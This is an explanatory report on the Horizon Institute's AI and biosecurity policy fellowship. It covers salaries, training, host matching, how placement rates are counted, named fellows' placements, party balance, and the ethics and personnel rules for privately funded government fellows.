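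Zwetsloot told the Chronicle in 2023 that Horizon wanted fellows to stay in public service, so it had to select people willing to work for public-sector salaries in the long run. He argued against very high pay because it would attract people who would not take a government salary afterwards. He also said that Horizon could not come close to private-sector salaries but tried hard to keep pay from becoming a reason to turn the fellowship down.

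Pay that is too low also affects who applies. People with children, debts or no savings drop out first, which leaves a larger share of applicants who can afford a pay cut or are especially committed to a cause. A low salary could therefore favour people with strong beliefs about AI risk, even if nobody asked applicants about those beliefs.

The new senior level is hardest to reconcile with Zwetsloot's argument. Someone with 12 years of experience and a leadership job in technology might well refuse $130,000, so Horizon probably has to offer more to recruit them. But few permanent jobs in a congressional office pay $190,000, so a senior fellow who wanted to stay would probably have to take a pay cut. The higher salary makes more sense if Horizon mainly wants senior people's help for a year or two.

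## Training people and matching them with host offices

A candidate who accepts Horizon's offer gets a training course and help finding a host, but does not yet have a job. Horizon starts paying a salary only when the placement begins.

### What the training covers

For its first class, Open Philanthropy planned eight weeks of part-time training at about seven hours a week, plus a weekend in Washington. For the 2023 class, it lengthened the course to ten weeks at seven to ten hours a week, with readings, virtual talks and interactive sessions, some on weekday evenings. It also added a remote weekend near the start and kept the Washington weekend for the end. Candidates could keep a full-time job or finish a degree during the training.

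Open Philanthropy wanted the course to improve candidates' writing and analysis, explain the institutions they would deal with, and help them work out which offices to approach. Zwetsloot described much the same course to the Chronicle of Philanthropy in 2023, after Horizon had taken over. He said candidates learned who the players in policy are and how to be effective among them, partly from guest speakers with long experience.

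Horizon singles out memo writing in its notices as a skill the course teaches. A policy memo is a short document in which staff explain an issue to a member of Congress or an official and recommend what to do. Researchers used to setting out all their evidence before reaching a conclusion have to learn to start with the recommendation and leave out most of the evidence.

The course for the 2027 class runs from January to March. It is still part-time and remote until the closing weekend in Washington, when candidates meet dozens of technology experts from across the policy world. Horizon's notice doesn't list weekly hours, but the dates allow for about ten weeks. Candidates start looking for a host just after the weekend, so the people they meet there can help almost immediately.

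The notice for the 2026 class on Opportunity Desk, a listings site, included AI and biosecurity policy debates among the subjects, while the 2027 notice mentions policy analysis instead. The new wording is weak evidence that the course itself changed, but critics of Horizon's funding would most want to examine the debates. Zwetsloot told the Chronicle that Horizon does not "impart policy positions on fellows." Even so, whoever chooses the speakers and readings has to decide which risks to cover. Horizon's notices name neither the speakers nor the readings, so applicants cannot judge the balance of the course from them.

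A hundred hours of training, or two and a half working weeks, is probably enough to learn how a bill moves through committees or which agency handles export controls. *Apply to the Open Philanthropy Technology Policy Fellowship* (2022) described this kind of knowledge as fairly easy to teach. Fellows have to learn most of the job from their hosts. Under the 2023 rules, they also had mentors during the placement and continued to meet as a class, sometimes with senior policy leaders.

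### The separate course for Congress

Open Philanthropy made different arrangements for candidates who wanted to work in Congress. In the first two rounds, they were to train full-time in Washington for three weeks, in January or June, and then spend three weeks interviewing with offices in person. Because they had to leave their jobs and move before they had a host office, Open Philanthropy paid them from the start of training.

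An "institutional partner" helped run this course. Open Philanthropy did not name the partner, but said it had placed every one of the dozens of people it had trained. The partner was almost certainly TechCongress, which also trains its fellows for three weeks in January and then sends them to interviews on Capitol Hill. AAAS is less likely, because it had placed far more than dozens of people since 1973. Horizon's 2023 grant to TechCongress is also consistent with TechCongress being the partner, although the tax return does not link the money to training.

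TechCongress (2026) describes what its own fellows did over three weeks in January 2026. In the first week, they mapped the groups that deal with Congress and studied its structure, its committees' jurisdictions and how a bill moves through it. In the second, they practised writing memos and learned how to plan a hearing. Former fellows took them through real cases, including Lacey Strahm's work on national data privacy for the House Energy and Commerce Committee. They also visited the Congressional Research Service, which answers research questions for members and staff. In the last days, they learned how to find a suitable office, and on January 29 TechCongress invited congressional staff to a launch event to meet them.

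Horizon fellows took part in some of this. TechCongress published photographs of them with its own fellows on a tour of Capitol Hill and at the launch event, so the two organisations were still cooperating in early 2026. But all tracks now go through the same training and placement process, according to Horizon's 2027 notice, posted by Binghamton University. Horizon probably trains its congressional candidates with those on its other tracks and shares a few events with TechCongress, though the photographs don't rule out a fuller joint course.

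The common timetable is safer for candidates, who no longer have to give up a job before finding an office, but it may be less convenient for Congress. TechCongress fellows interview in February and March, whereas Horizon's 2027 candidates will begin in April, three months after a new Congress convenes. By then many offices will have filled their permanent jobs and divided the issues among their staff. An office can still take a fellow then, because fellows don't draw on its salary budget, but the fellow may have less choice of subjects.

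### How matching works

Matching starts with conversations about the candidate's skills and interests. Under the 2023 rules, programme staff and the candidate first identified possible hosts. The staff then introduced the candidate to people who worked or had worked in those offices. These exploratory talks came before any interviews, and a former employee could tell the candidate things about a supervisor that a job description would not include.

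The candidate then drew up a shortlist, and the programme introduced them to the hiring managers. Staff also commented on writing samples and coached the candidate for interviews. After the interviews, hosts decided whether to make an offer, and the candidate chose among any offers. The programme then helped with the host's administrative requirements, which can be considerable in a federal agency. Candidates for agencies and think tanks had two months from the end of training to find a host, and could do the whole search remotely.

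A host does not have to take anyone, and a candidate can turn down an offer and keep looking until the deadline. Zwetsloot told the Chronicle that someone had compared Horizon's work to a dating app, a comparison he only partly accepted. He thought the harder problem was cultural, because engineers and government hiring managers have very different backgrounds and often need someone to help them understand each other.

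Horizon cannot place a candidate in an office that does not want them, but it has some influence over where people go. The 2026 notice described Horizon as connecting candidates with prospective hosts. The 2027 notice makes it clearer that fellows choose which hosts to pursue, while Horizon supports them with introductions, feedback and interview preparation. Still, fellows who have never worked in Washington will have trouble telling a good office from a bad one and are likely to take Horizon's advice seriously.

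Candidates have been in a strong position when seeking placements, at least in Congress. TechCongress received seven placement offers for each fellow it selected in 2020, and 100 offices were interested in AAAS's 30 congressional fellows in 2019, according to figures Open Philanthropy cited in 2021. Horizon reports that most of its fellows receive more than one offer. Placements in executive agencies may be harder to arrange, because a security clearance or a slow personnel office can delay or prevent a placement even when the hiring manager wants the fellow.

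Candidates in the 2023 class who found no host by the deadline had to leave the programme. Open Philanthropy gave candidates "ultimate responsibility" for finding a host, although it expected an overwhelming majority to succeed. Candidates on the agency or think tank track who failed would have lost a few months of evenings. Congressional candidates risked more because they would already have left their jobs and moved to Washington, though they were paid for the six weeks of training and matching. Horizon does not state in its 2027 notice what happens to candidates who find no host.

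Zwetsloot said in 2023 that a fellow could spend the first year at a think tank and the second in Congress or an agency, or the other way round. This gives fellows who chose badly, or who have become more attractive to hosts after a year in Washington, another chance to find a suitable placement.

### What a 100 percent placement rate means

In *Senior Program Associate (Accelerator & Fellowship)* (January 2026), the Horizon Institute for Public Service advertised a 100 percent placement rate. Such a figure depends on who counts as a fellow. Under Open Philanthropy's rules for the 2023 class, candidates became "fellows" only once they had secured a host. By that definition, the placement rate is always 100 percent, even if some candidates never find a host.

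Suppose that 20 people accept a place in a class. Two drop out during training, one because of a promotion and the other because of a family illness. The remaining 18 look for a host, and 16 find one before the deadline. The programme could then report that 90% of the class completed training, that about 89% of those who looked for a host found one, or that 80% of those who accepted a place found a host.

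| People counted | Number | Placed | Placement rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone who accepted a place | 20 | 16 | 80 percent |
| Everyone who looked for a host | 18 | 16 | 89 percent |
| Everyone who officially became a fellow | 16 | 16 | 100 percent |

All three rates are correct. The middle rate is most useful to an applicant who wants to know the chance of finding a host after training. The 80 percent figure matters more to a donor, because the programme has spent money on training all 20.

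The first class's 100 percent placement rate does not depend on this definition, because Open Philanthropy counted all its finalists, its term for people who had not yet found a host. Founders Pledge later also reported a 100 percent rate but did not explain whom it had counted. The people it interviewed in the policy world thought well of the placements.

Horizon now uses "fellow" for people who are still in training or matching. If its match rate counts the same people, anyone who looks for a host and fails should lower it. This may be why Horizon's claim has become slightly weaker. The January 2026 job notice appeared while the 35 members of the 2026 class were still in training, so its 100 percent can only have covered earlier classes. By July, after the months set aside for matching that class, the notice for 2027 had changed to "nearly 100%." One unmatched person out of 35 would put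 the class's rate at 97 percent. Horizon may also have decided to word the claim more carefully.

Fellows can easily drop out of placement counts. TechCongress welcomed 16 fellows in January 2026, but its list of where they are serving has 15 names. The missing fellow may have left for a better job, failed to find an office or asked not to be listed. The placement rate for that class is 94 or 100 percent, depending on the reason.

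Even on the strictest count, a placement rate close to 100 percent would be weak evidence that the training works, because demand for free skilled staff is so high. An applicant would learn more from the number of offers per candidate or the share of candidates who got their first choice.

### From application to first day in the 2027 class

Horizon's application deadline was 11:59 p.m. on August 30, 2026, "Anywhere on Earth," a convention that sets deadlines by the last time zone to finish the day. An applicant in Seattle therefore had until 4:59 a.m. on August 31.

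In the autumn, she has interviews and takes a short paid work test, while Horizon checks her references. Horizon planned to make most offers by the end of November, so she has about a month to accept and rearrange her evenings. From January to March 2027, she keeps her job and studies part-time, for 7 to 10 hours a week if the workload is the same as in 2023. In March, she flies to Washington for the closing weekend.

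She starts matching in April. With Horizon's help she makes a shortlist of six offices, talks to former staff of four of them and interviews with three. By mid-May she has two offers, one from an office in the Department of Commerce and one from an office in the Department of State. She picks Commerce because her supervisor there seems to have more time for her. She and the office agree on a start date. She completes the agency's paperwork in June, gives notice at work and moves across the country.

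She starts work in early July, a little over ten months after the deadline and about seven months after the offer. Horizon pays her no salary until then, so giving notice at her old job is the riskiest step. If the agency needs another six weeks for its checks after she has left, she may have to live on savings. A cautious candidate would wait for a confirmed start date before resigning.

The calendar suits students better than it suits her. Someone who graduates in May 2027 can train during their last term, find a think tank in April or May, and start as a junior fellow that summer without a gap. But the first fellowship term is only six months, so they may be looking for a renewal or another job by the end of the year.

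### The Career Accelerator

Zwetsloot told the Chronicle in 2023 that fellowships were "not a long-term solution by themselves." He said they were too small and that the government needed its own permanent expertise. In its January 2026 job notice, Horizon called staff capacity the biggest obstacle to expanding the fellowship, much as Muehlhauser had in 2021. It has therefore added several programmes that need less staff time per person.

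The largest is the Career Accelerator, a part-time, remote programme that Horizon launched in April 2025 for people who want to find their own way into AI policy. The first two cohorts together had more than 60 participants, including 45 in the second, according to Horizon Institute for Public Service's *Program Director (Career Accelerator)*. Horizon planned to expand the programme to between 100 and 150 participants a year, in three or four cohorts.

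The current cohort runs from September 2026 to May 2027. According to La Follette School of Public Affairs' *Apply by 6/21 for Horizon’s AI policy Career Accelerator (virtual Sept-May)* (2026), each participant gets a mentor with policy experience and advice from Horizon's staff, who also comment on applications, introduce participants to hiring managers and share some unadvertised openings. The optional training lasts four to six weeks and takes up to about five hours a week. The rest of the program typically takes less than two hours a week.

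Participants can also ask for a grant of up to $100,000. It can cover a move to Washington for a particular job, a course or conference, or living costs during an unpaid or low-paid policy role. Horizon judges each request by how much it expects the money to help the person's policy career. By January 2026 it had committed about $400,000. If the 15 grants it reported approving account for all of that sum, the average was about $27,000. The total is roughly what Horizon pays three 2026 fellows in a year, including allowances, but it excludes the cost of mentoring and advice.

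The Accelerator can help people for whom a year or two in Washington doesn't make sense. An undergraduate can try a summer internship in Congress before committing to anything longer. A professor can look for a part-time affiliation with a think tank while keeping an academic job. Horizon also considers exceptional foreign applicants for paths that don't require visa sponsorship, such as graduate school or remote research.

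The Accelerator also accepts experienced policy staff who want to move into AI, many of whom probably need knowledge and contacts in the field more than a placement in an office. It can also lead straight to a permanent job, which the employer pays for and which has no two-year limit.

The disadvantage is that participants have to find the work themselves. Horizon's introductions help, but an employer who has to pay a salary will be harder to convince than an office that gets a fellow for free. A grant for an unpaid role removes that difficulty, and in practice makes the participant similar to a fellow, but with a shorter term and less supervision from Horizon.

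### Workshops, website and newer programmes

Horizon's Washington workshops are for people at an earlier stage, who may not know whether they want a policy career. Horizon runs the three-day AI Innovation and Security Policy Workshop with the Foundation for American Innovation, a technology think tank that also has a Conservative AI Policy Fellowship. The 2025 workshop had 42 participants. For the August 21–23, 2026 workshop, the hosts again offered to cover travel and accommodation, according to Harvard University's *Horizon Institute for Public Service and the Foundation for American Innovation* (2026).

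Past participants have included engineers at AI labs, military personnel, law students and analysts at trading firms. The 2026 programme covered subjects including export controls, cybersecurity, AI's effects on jobs and child protection online, and gave participants time to meet officials and hiring managers. Nearly 90 percent of those who came in 2025 said they were more excited about a policy career afterwards, though excitement at the end of a free weekend in Washington is weak evidence that they would pursue one. By 2026, some attendees were working at or affiliated with organisations including the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, the Heritage Foundation and the American Enterprise Institute, but some of them might have got there without attending.

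A workshop can also help people find out within three days that they dislike policy work. The Foundation for American Innovation describes the event as a chance for AI experts to test their fit for it. A fellow who finds out in October has already moved house and taken a place that another candidate wanted. The partnership probably also helps Horizon reach conservatives, who might be wary of an organisation that began inside Open Philanthropy.

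Horizon has held similar events on biosecurity. In October 2025 it ran a three-day workshop on AI and biology in Washington with Brown University's Pandemic Center and the Scowcroft Institute at Texas A&M University, according to Grantable's *AIxBio Game Changers Workshop*. Horizon expected to run at least three or four career workshops and one or two rounds of the fellowship in 2026 (Horizon Institute for Public Service's *Program Director (Talent)*).

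Horizon's careers website, launched in November 2023, reaches far more people than any of these and had passed 150,000 users by January 2026. It explains how policy careers work, and it is the only one of these programmes open to people who were turned down by Horizon or never intended to apply. The number of users does not show how many of them changed careers. Horizon gives a better indication for its events, advising and headhunting, which by the same date had supported over 1,000 people and led to "many dozens" of job changes. Headhunting can also fill permanent jobs on the employer's own payroll.

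Horizon had also recently started an AI Policy Leadership Network, which its January 2026 job notice mentions but does not describe. The name suggests a group for people who already hold influential posts. If so, it could keep them in touch across offices and parties for longer than a placement in a single office can.

There is even less evidence of a state-level fellowship. Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, describes Horizon as expanding to state-level fellowships in Texas but gives no dates or hosts. Its figures are not always reliable, as it reports 150 fellows placed, well above Horizon's own count. The expansion is still plausible, because states pass their own AI laws and a fellow in Washington is of little direct help to a legislator in Austin.

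## Where fellows have been placed

Open Philanthropy announced the first class of 15 fellows in 2022. Ten worked at think tanks, three at federal agencies and two in Congress. Ten of the 15 worked on AI and the other five on biosecurity.

| Fellow | Track | Subject | Host office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lisa Einstein | Executive branch | AI | Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency |
| Jess Rogers | Executive branch | Biosecurity | Office of the Under Secretary of Defense for Policy |
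| Katarina Watney | Executive branch | Biosecurity | Department of Health and Human Services |
| Max Katz | Congress | AI | Senator Martin Heinrich |
| Julia Pan | Congress | AI | Senate Commerce Subcommittee on Space and Science |
| Aurelia Attal-Juncqua | Think tank | Biosecurity | Center for Health Security |
| Jassi Pannu | Think tank | Biosecurity | Center for Health Security |
| Shayna Korol | Think tank (junior) | Biosecurity | Nuclear Threat Initiative |
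| Di Cooke | Think tank | AI | Center for Strategic and International Studies |
| Joseph Keller | Think tank | AI | Brookings Institution |
| Siddarth Srinivasan | Think tank | AI | Brookings Institution |
| Matt O'Shaughnessy | Think tank | AI | Carnegie Endowment for International Peace |
| Hadrien Pouget | Think tank (junior) | AI | Carnegie Endowment for International Peace |
| Krystal Jackson | Think tank (junior) | AI | Center for Security and Emerging Technology |
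| Michael Yang | Think tank (junior) | AI | Center for Democracy and Technology |

Junior fellows account for part of the imbalance, because they could only go to think tanks. Of the other fellows, six went to think tanks and five to government.

Two of the five biosecurity fellows joined an agency, compared with one of the ten AI fellows. Both biosecurity fellows had already worked with federal departments. Rogers, a nonproliferation lawyer, had worked at the State Department and led projects for several departments from a national laboratory. Watney had run biological and chemical threat reduction work as a government contractor. These numbers are tiny, but agencies have long employed people to work on biological weapons, and there were probably fewer openings for AI policy specialists in 2022.

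At least three of the think tank fellows already had a link to their host. Jackson had held an earlier fellowship on the same CSET project. Pannu was in another of the Center for Health Security's fellowship programmes, and Attal-Juncqua was studying part-time for a doctorate at Johns Hopkins University, which houses the center. A host takes less risk with someone it knows, but the programme also adds less if the host might have taken that person on anyway.

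### Think tanks with the same funder

The ten think tank fellows went to seven organisations. At least one of these, CSET, already got most of its money from Open Philanthropy.

For the first class, Open Philanthropy recommended grants to some host organisations as well as to individual fellows. A think tank could therefore become a grantee by taking a fellow, which makes it harder to count the other grantees. The grant page does not name the hosts that received grants or show how much of the $2.87 million went to them.

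The overlap continued after the first class. RAND, a large research organisation that advises the government, received $15.5 million from Open Philanthropy in April and May 2023 for work on AI and biosecurity. Politico reported that RAND also had Horizon fellows by October.

Placing a fellow at a think tank that Open Philanthropy already funds is much like slightly increasing the think tank's grant. A fellow in a Senate office extends Open Philanthropy's reach more, because Open Philanthropy can't simply give the office a grant to hire an AI specialist.

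### Later classes

The 2025 class had 27 fellows, according to Longterm Wiki, whose automated checker confirmed the figure against Horizon's review of the year. Horizon reported more than 80 placements in total by January 2026, which leaves roughly 50 for the 2023 and 2024 classes together. Founders Pledge gives a consistent figure of more than 50 placements on a page that appears to predate the 2025 class, because it refers to Antony Blinken as secretary of state.

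Horizon's recruitment notices list some past hosts but not the number of fellows each track received. The table combines those hosts with ones named in press reports. Only the first row is complete, and the later rows mix current and former placements.

| Date and source | Executive branch | Congress | Think tanks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, Open Philanthropy | CISA, Defense, Health and Human Services | Senator Heinrich, Senate Commerce | The seven listed above |
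| October 2023, Politico | Defense, Homeland Security, State | Senators Heinrich, Rounds, Young and Blumenthal, House Science, Senate Commerce | RAND, CSET |
| November 2025, Washington Examiner | Defense, Commerce, White House | Senator Banks, House Foreign Affairs | Heritage Foundation, RAND |
| July 2026, Horizon's notice | Commerce, State, DARPA | Senate Commerce, House Select Committee on the CCP | Foundation for American Innovation, Carnegie |

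CISA is the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, part of the Department of Homeland Security. DARPA is the Pentagon's advanced research agency, and the CCP is the Chinese Communist Party.

In a little over a year, the number of congressional offices that had hosted Horizon fellows grew from two to at least six. Some of the new placements may have gone to fellows from the first class who changed hosts for their second year, so the number of placements in each track may not match the number of people who entered through it.

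Congress probably still receives a minority of fellows. The Washington Examiner counted 15 in congressional offices. If that count covers every class up to 2025, as the wording suggests, less than 19 percent of the 80 or more fellows went to Congress, compared with 13 percent of the first class. The share would be somewhat higher if the count left out committee staff. The newspaper gave no totals for agencies or think tanks, so most of the other 65 or more fellows could have gone to either.

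Fellows' broad fields have hardly changed. In November 2023, the Chronicle of Philanthropy reported that most fellows had backgrounds in AI or biotechnology and that one worked on space. In its January 2026 job notice, the Horizon Institute for Public Service described its fellows as working mainly on AI and biotechnology.

Fellows have worked on varied subjects within those fields. Zwetsloot told the Chronicle about fellows who studied technology infrastructure in Africa, biotechnology research in Russia and how to audit AI tools for equity. More recently, some have worked on export controls, the rules that limit sales of sensitive technology abroad. None of the 15 biographies from 2022 mentions export controls. Horizon's profiles include a fellow who supported export controls at the House Foreign Affairs Committee and a data scientist at the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce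 Department agency that administers them. The data scientist studied whether the controls could reduce risks involving both AI and biology.

### Republican offices and conservative think tanks

Nine of the 15 congressional fellows in the Washington Examiner's count worked in Republican offices and six in Democratic ones. The programme's first two congressional fellows, in 2022, worked for Heinrich, a Democrat from New Mexico, and for a Senate subcommittee that Democrats then controlled. By October 2023, the four senators with Horizon fellows were Democrats Heinrich and Richard Blumenthal and Republicans Mike Rounds and Todd Young.

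Party control is the simplest explanation for the shift. Republicans took the House in January 2023 and the Senate two years later, which gave them most of the committee jobs and more say over what reached a vote. Fellows who wanted to work on bills that might pass had good reason to look for Republican hosts. But the total is small, and if two of the nine had chosen Democratic offices, Democrats would have had the majority. TechCongress's 2026 class leans slightly toward Democratic offices, despite Republican control of both chambers.

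Republican interest in China probably helped too. The Washington Examiner noted that national security hawks and effective altruists both tend to support export controls on advanced chips, for overlapping reasons. A candidate worried about AI risk could find common ground with a Republican office that wanted to keep those chips from China's military. Senator Jim Banks of Indiana, who hosted a fellow, introduced a bill in August 2025 to give American buyers priority over foreign ones for the most advanced chips. His office did not respond when the newspaper asked whether the fellow had helped shape the bill.

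Horizon has also placed fellows at conservative think tanks, which were missing from the 2022 list. The Washington Examiner reported that the Heritage Foundation had recruited fellows, and Horizon listed the Foundation for American Innovation, its partner in the workshops for newcomers, as a past host in its July 2026 notice. Neither source gives the number of fellows at either think tank, and each may have hosted only one, so this is better evidence that conservative think tanks will accept Horizon fellows than that such placements are common.

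### What shapes the pattern

Security clearances and slow hiring make agencies harder to join than think tanks, and the delays are a bigger problem for someone on a short term than for a permanent employee. If a fellow with a 12-month term waits four months for a clearance after starting, they can't attend some of their supervisor's meetings for a third of the term. A host with classified work therefore has more reason to prefer fellows who have held clearances before.

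In Congress, fellows have often gone to members who were already leading on technology. In 2023, Heinrich, Rounds and Young were the three senators working most closely with then-majority leader Chuck Schumer on AI legislation, and each had a Horizon fellow. The three also had fellows from other programmes. Akin Gump's *Senator Offices Appoint Technical AI Advisors* (2023) lists Heinrich and Rounds among the hosts of six AI specialists from the AAAS fellowship, and Axios (2023) reported that a mathematician from the same programme was researching policy options and drafting legislation for Young. In 2025, Rounds hosted a TechCongress fellow who worked on AI and science policy.

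The fellowship probably adds more expertise to offices that already had some than to those that had none. Offices with an active AI agenda have work for a specialist and aides who can supervise it, while an office that has never handled the subject may need a specialist more but be less likely to ask for one. Fellows also tend to favour busy offices, where they can learn more and have a better chance of affecting policy. Horizon leaves the choice to fellows and hosts, which protects it from the charge that it steers people towards useful posts but does little to correct the imbalance.

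A member's other duties can matter as much as committee seats. Young's spokesperson said the senator's Horizon fellow specialised in biosecurity and had little to do with AI policy. The fellow mostly helped with Young's role on the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, which Congress set up as an advisory body. Horizon has since listed the commission among the places where its alumni have found full-time jobs.

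Some hosts also regularly take fellows. An aide at the Senate Commerce Committee told Politico that the committee had a long history with fellowship programmes. Such a committee already knows how to handle the paperwork and what to ask of someone staying for a year. Horizon still listed the committee among past hosts in 2026, four years after the first placement there.

### From the Senate to a permanent job

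Julia Pan, who has a bachelor's degree in cognitive science, joined the Senate Commerce Committee's space and science subcommittee. She had worked at Dcode, an accelerator that helps technology startups sell to the federal government, and earlier as a consumer protection paralegal at the Federal Trade Commission. She had also researched AI ethics at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center.

An aide told Politico in 2023 that the committee had hired its Horizon AI fellow full-time. Politico didn't name the fellow, but it was almost certainly Pan, the only member of the first class placed there. The fellow had worked largely on policy related to the CHIPS and Science Act, a 2022 law that subsidises American chip factories and authorises spending on research, including AI research. Congress passed the law in the summer Pan started, so much of the work probably concerned how agencies carried it out.

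A committee can keep a fellow's expertise after the fellowship by hiring them. A committee that has watched a fellow work for a year can judge them much better than it could from an interview, but it also needs a vacancy and money for the salary.

Max Katz, the astrophysicist from the chipmaker NVIDIA, had a more technical background. In Heinrich's office he supported work on technology and energy, as well as the Senate AI Caucus, a group of senators interested in AI. Photographs from a closed meeting between senators and technology executives in September 2023 showed at least two Horizon fellows, from the offices of Heinrich and Rounds. The fellow from Heinrich's office may well have been Katz in a second year. Heinrich's spokesperson said the office's AI fellow always worked under senior aides and legislative staff.

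Katz's knowledge of computing hardware suited an office that dealt with both energy and AI, because large AI systems need a lot of electricity. An AI specialist with more machine learning experience but no hardware background might have been less useful to Heinrich.

Blumenthal's fellow worked at OpenAI immediately before joining his Senate office. A recent employee knows how an AI company operates, but the office has to consider whether loyalty to the company affects the fellow's advice. Zwetsloot told the Chronicle that some former employees of large AI companies are quite critical of them because of what they saw there.

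### From a think tank to an agency

Georgetown University's *Horizon Fellow Brian O'Neil ('25) Enters the Policy World* reports that O'Neil, a member of the 2025 class, would start his fellowship in June at the Council on Strategic Risks, a security think tank, and then move to the executive branch. He had worked at several biotechnology startups before taking a master's degree at Georgetown in biological threats and infectious disease, and he applied to Horizon on a professor's recommendation.

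Georgetown doesn't explain why the think tank came first, but that order has clear advantages. O'Neil could do policy work there while an agency completed its checks, and he would join the agency with some experience of Washington. Federal hiring was in disarray in mid-2025, so it was also sensible not to depend entirely on an agency's start date. The risk was that the agency would change its mind in the meantime.

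Zwetsloot told the Chronicle that one fellow in the first class helped run the Department of Health and Human Services' programme of free COVID home tests and masks, in a new office that might otherwise have had trouble finding staff. He was probably referring to Katarina Watney, the only member of that class placed at the department. Her host coordinated operations and emergency response, so the job involved running a public service as well as advising on policy.

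This work was useful, but it had little to do with the long-term catastrophic risks that led Open Philanthropy to start the programme. An office handling an emergency will assign a capable fellow to whatever is most urgent. A donor who wants fellows to concentrate on long-term risks has to accept this or fund a think tank project instead.

### Lisa Einstein at CISA

Lisa Einstein went from fellow to chief AI officer of a federal agency in about two years. She had danced professionally, taught physics in Guinea with the Peace Corps and led a research team on disruptive technologies for the retired general H. R. McMaster. She was the first person at Stanford to combine a master's degree in computer science, focused on AI, with one in international policy, focused on cybersecurity, according to the Freeman Spogli Institute's *Lisa Einstein to Lead Artificial Intelligence Efforts*.

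Lisa Einstein was placed at CISA, which leads the defence of federal networks and coordinates the protection of power grids, hospitals and other critical infrastructure. She became executive director of its outside advisory committee on cybersecurity in 2022 and its senior adviser on AI in 2023 (Intelligence Community News' *CISA names Lisa Einstein first chief AI officer*). She led the agency's AI Roadmap, which covered CISA's own use of AI, the security of AI systems and the danger that attackers would use AI against infrastructure (Stanford HAI's *Lisa Einstein*). On August 1, 2024, CISA announced her as its first chief AI officer.

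She resigned in February 2025, during the Trump administration's mass layoffs. Nextgov/FCW's *CISA's chief AI officer resigned last month* (2025) cites a person familiar with the matter who said she left voluntarily. She had turned down the agency's offer of deferred resignation, which let federal employees stop working but stay on the payroll for some months. Although she had been at CISA since 2022, she was still a probationary employee and so had less protection against dismissal.

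CISA was about to hire around five people for Lisa Einstein's AI team, but the layoffs and a federal hiring freeze prevented this. She now advises research at the Stanford Intelligent Systems Laboratory, according to the French-American Foundation's *Lisa Einstein*.

She rose quickly because CISA needed someone who understood both AI and cybersecurity just as the subject became urgent. The Biden administration's 2023 order on AI had also required agencies to create chief AI officer posts. President Trump rescinded the order on his first day back in office. Fellows who build their careers around one administration's priority can lose much of their standing when the next administration takes office.

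### Agencies since 2025

The executive branch track could have continued despite the hiring freeze, because agencies don't pay fellows' salaries and a team that has lost staff may want outside help more than before. The Brookings count of AI job listings fell sharply after the start of 2025, but it is a better measure of permanent hiring than of fellowship placements.

Even when a fellow is free to the agency, the office needs someone to supervise them, personnel staff to process the agreement, and a hiring manager who believes the team will exist in a year. A new AI fellow at CISA in the summer of 2025 would have arrived after the chief AI officer had left and the agency had dropped its plans to expand her team. The government also lost more than 10,000 scientists with doctorates, which must have left other offices with fewer people who could guide a technical newcomer.

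The freeze also threatened fellows' chances of staying at their agencies after the fellowship. The fellow at the Bureau of Industry and Security received an offer to continue working in government, but agencies that can't fill vacancies can't hire their fellows, however good their work. Those fellows then have to find jobs in Congress, at think tanks or outside policy, and the agencies lose what they learned.

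Horizon still grew, from 27 fellows in 2025 to 35 in 2026. The larger class shows that overall demand held up, but demand in agencies may have fallen. Some candidates who would once have joined an agency may have gone to think tanks or congressional offices instead. Horizon's matching rate of nearly 100 percent would not show such a shift, because a candidate who gives up on an agency and joins a think tank still counts as matched.

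Horizon's July 2026 notice, which Binghamton University posted, lists the Departments of Commerce and State and DARPA among past hosts. It gives no dates, so all three placements could have started under President Biden. The notice shows that Horizon is still recruiting for the executive branch track. Fellows at the new senior level may lead projects and advise senior officials.

The AI Rapid Response Fellowship, which had an application deadline of July 22, 2026, is stronger evidence that agencies currently want fellows. Horizon would have little reason to recruit experienced people for quick placements unless it expected some agencies to accept them. People who already know the government also suit agencies that have lost staff, since those agencies may have urgent work but nobody free to teach a beginner.

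## Paying government staff from outside and limiting donor influence

Federal agencies and congressional offices take privately paid fellows under different rules. Agencies can use the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970, which lets people from outside organizations work temporarily in the federal government. Each chamber of Congress has its own ethics rules, which restrict what a fellow may work on.

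### What the Intergovernmental Personnel Act permits

The Act covers staff exchanges between federal agencies and state or local governments, universities and some nonprofits. Under the U.S. Code's *Government Organization and Employees*, a nonprofit qualifies if one of its principal functions is to offer advisory, research, educational or similar services to governments, or to universities concerned with public management. Horizon trains people for government and helps them find posts there, so it could plausibly qualify.

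The agency that wants the fellow decides whether to certify the nonprofit. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Temporary Assignments Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA)*, the nonprofit sends the agency its articles of incorporation, bylaws, proof of tax status and evidence of what it does. If the agency refuses, the nonprofit can ask the Office of Personnel Management, the government's central personnel office, to reconsider.

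An assignment can last two years, and the U.S. Code lets the head of the agency extend it by up to two more. The fellow, the agency and the nonprofit sign an agreement before the assignment starts. Either the agency or the nonprofit can end it at any time, with 30 days' notice where possible.

One condition is that a person who comes from a nonprofit must have worked there for at least 90 days in a "career position". Horizon starts paying fellows only when their placements begin, so someone who went straight from the training course to an agency would not seem to qualify as a Horizon employee. The agency may use a different legal authority for such fellows, or another organisation may formally employ them. The Federation of American Scientists, which received a grant from Horizon in 2023, was funding technology staff in federal agencies that year, according to *Key Congress Staffers in AI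 Debate Are Funded by Tech Giants* (Bordelon, 2023). It may have formally employed fellows for Horizon, though the grant alone doesn't show that.

The Act's definition of a federal agency does not support the claim, made by both Politico and the Washington Examiner, that the Act also lets nonprofits pay fellows in Congress. The definition covers executive agencies, military departments, federal courts and a handful of legislative bodies, including the Library of Congress, the Congressional Budget Office, the Botanic Garden and the long-abolished Office of Technology Assessment. It does not list the House, the Senate, their committees or their members' offices. The Office of Personnel Management can add "similar agencies" of the legislative branch, but a senator's office has little in common with the legislative agencies already listed.

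The error makes the arrangement in Congress sound more settled than it is, because congressional fellowships depend on a conditional exception to a ban on private support.

### The rules in Congress

Both chambers of Congress forbid private money for official work. According to the *House Ethics Manual* (2022), a House ethics committee decided in 1977 that the ban also covered donated labour, but it made an exception for fellowships. To qualify, a fellowship must mainly serve the fellow's education and must not give special interests an undue advantage. The Senate Ethics Committee's *Prohibition of Unofficial Office Accounts* sets out a similar exception and leaves the supervising senator to judge whether a programme is mainly educational.

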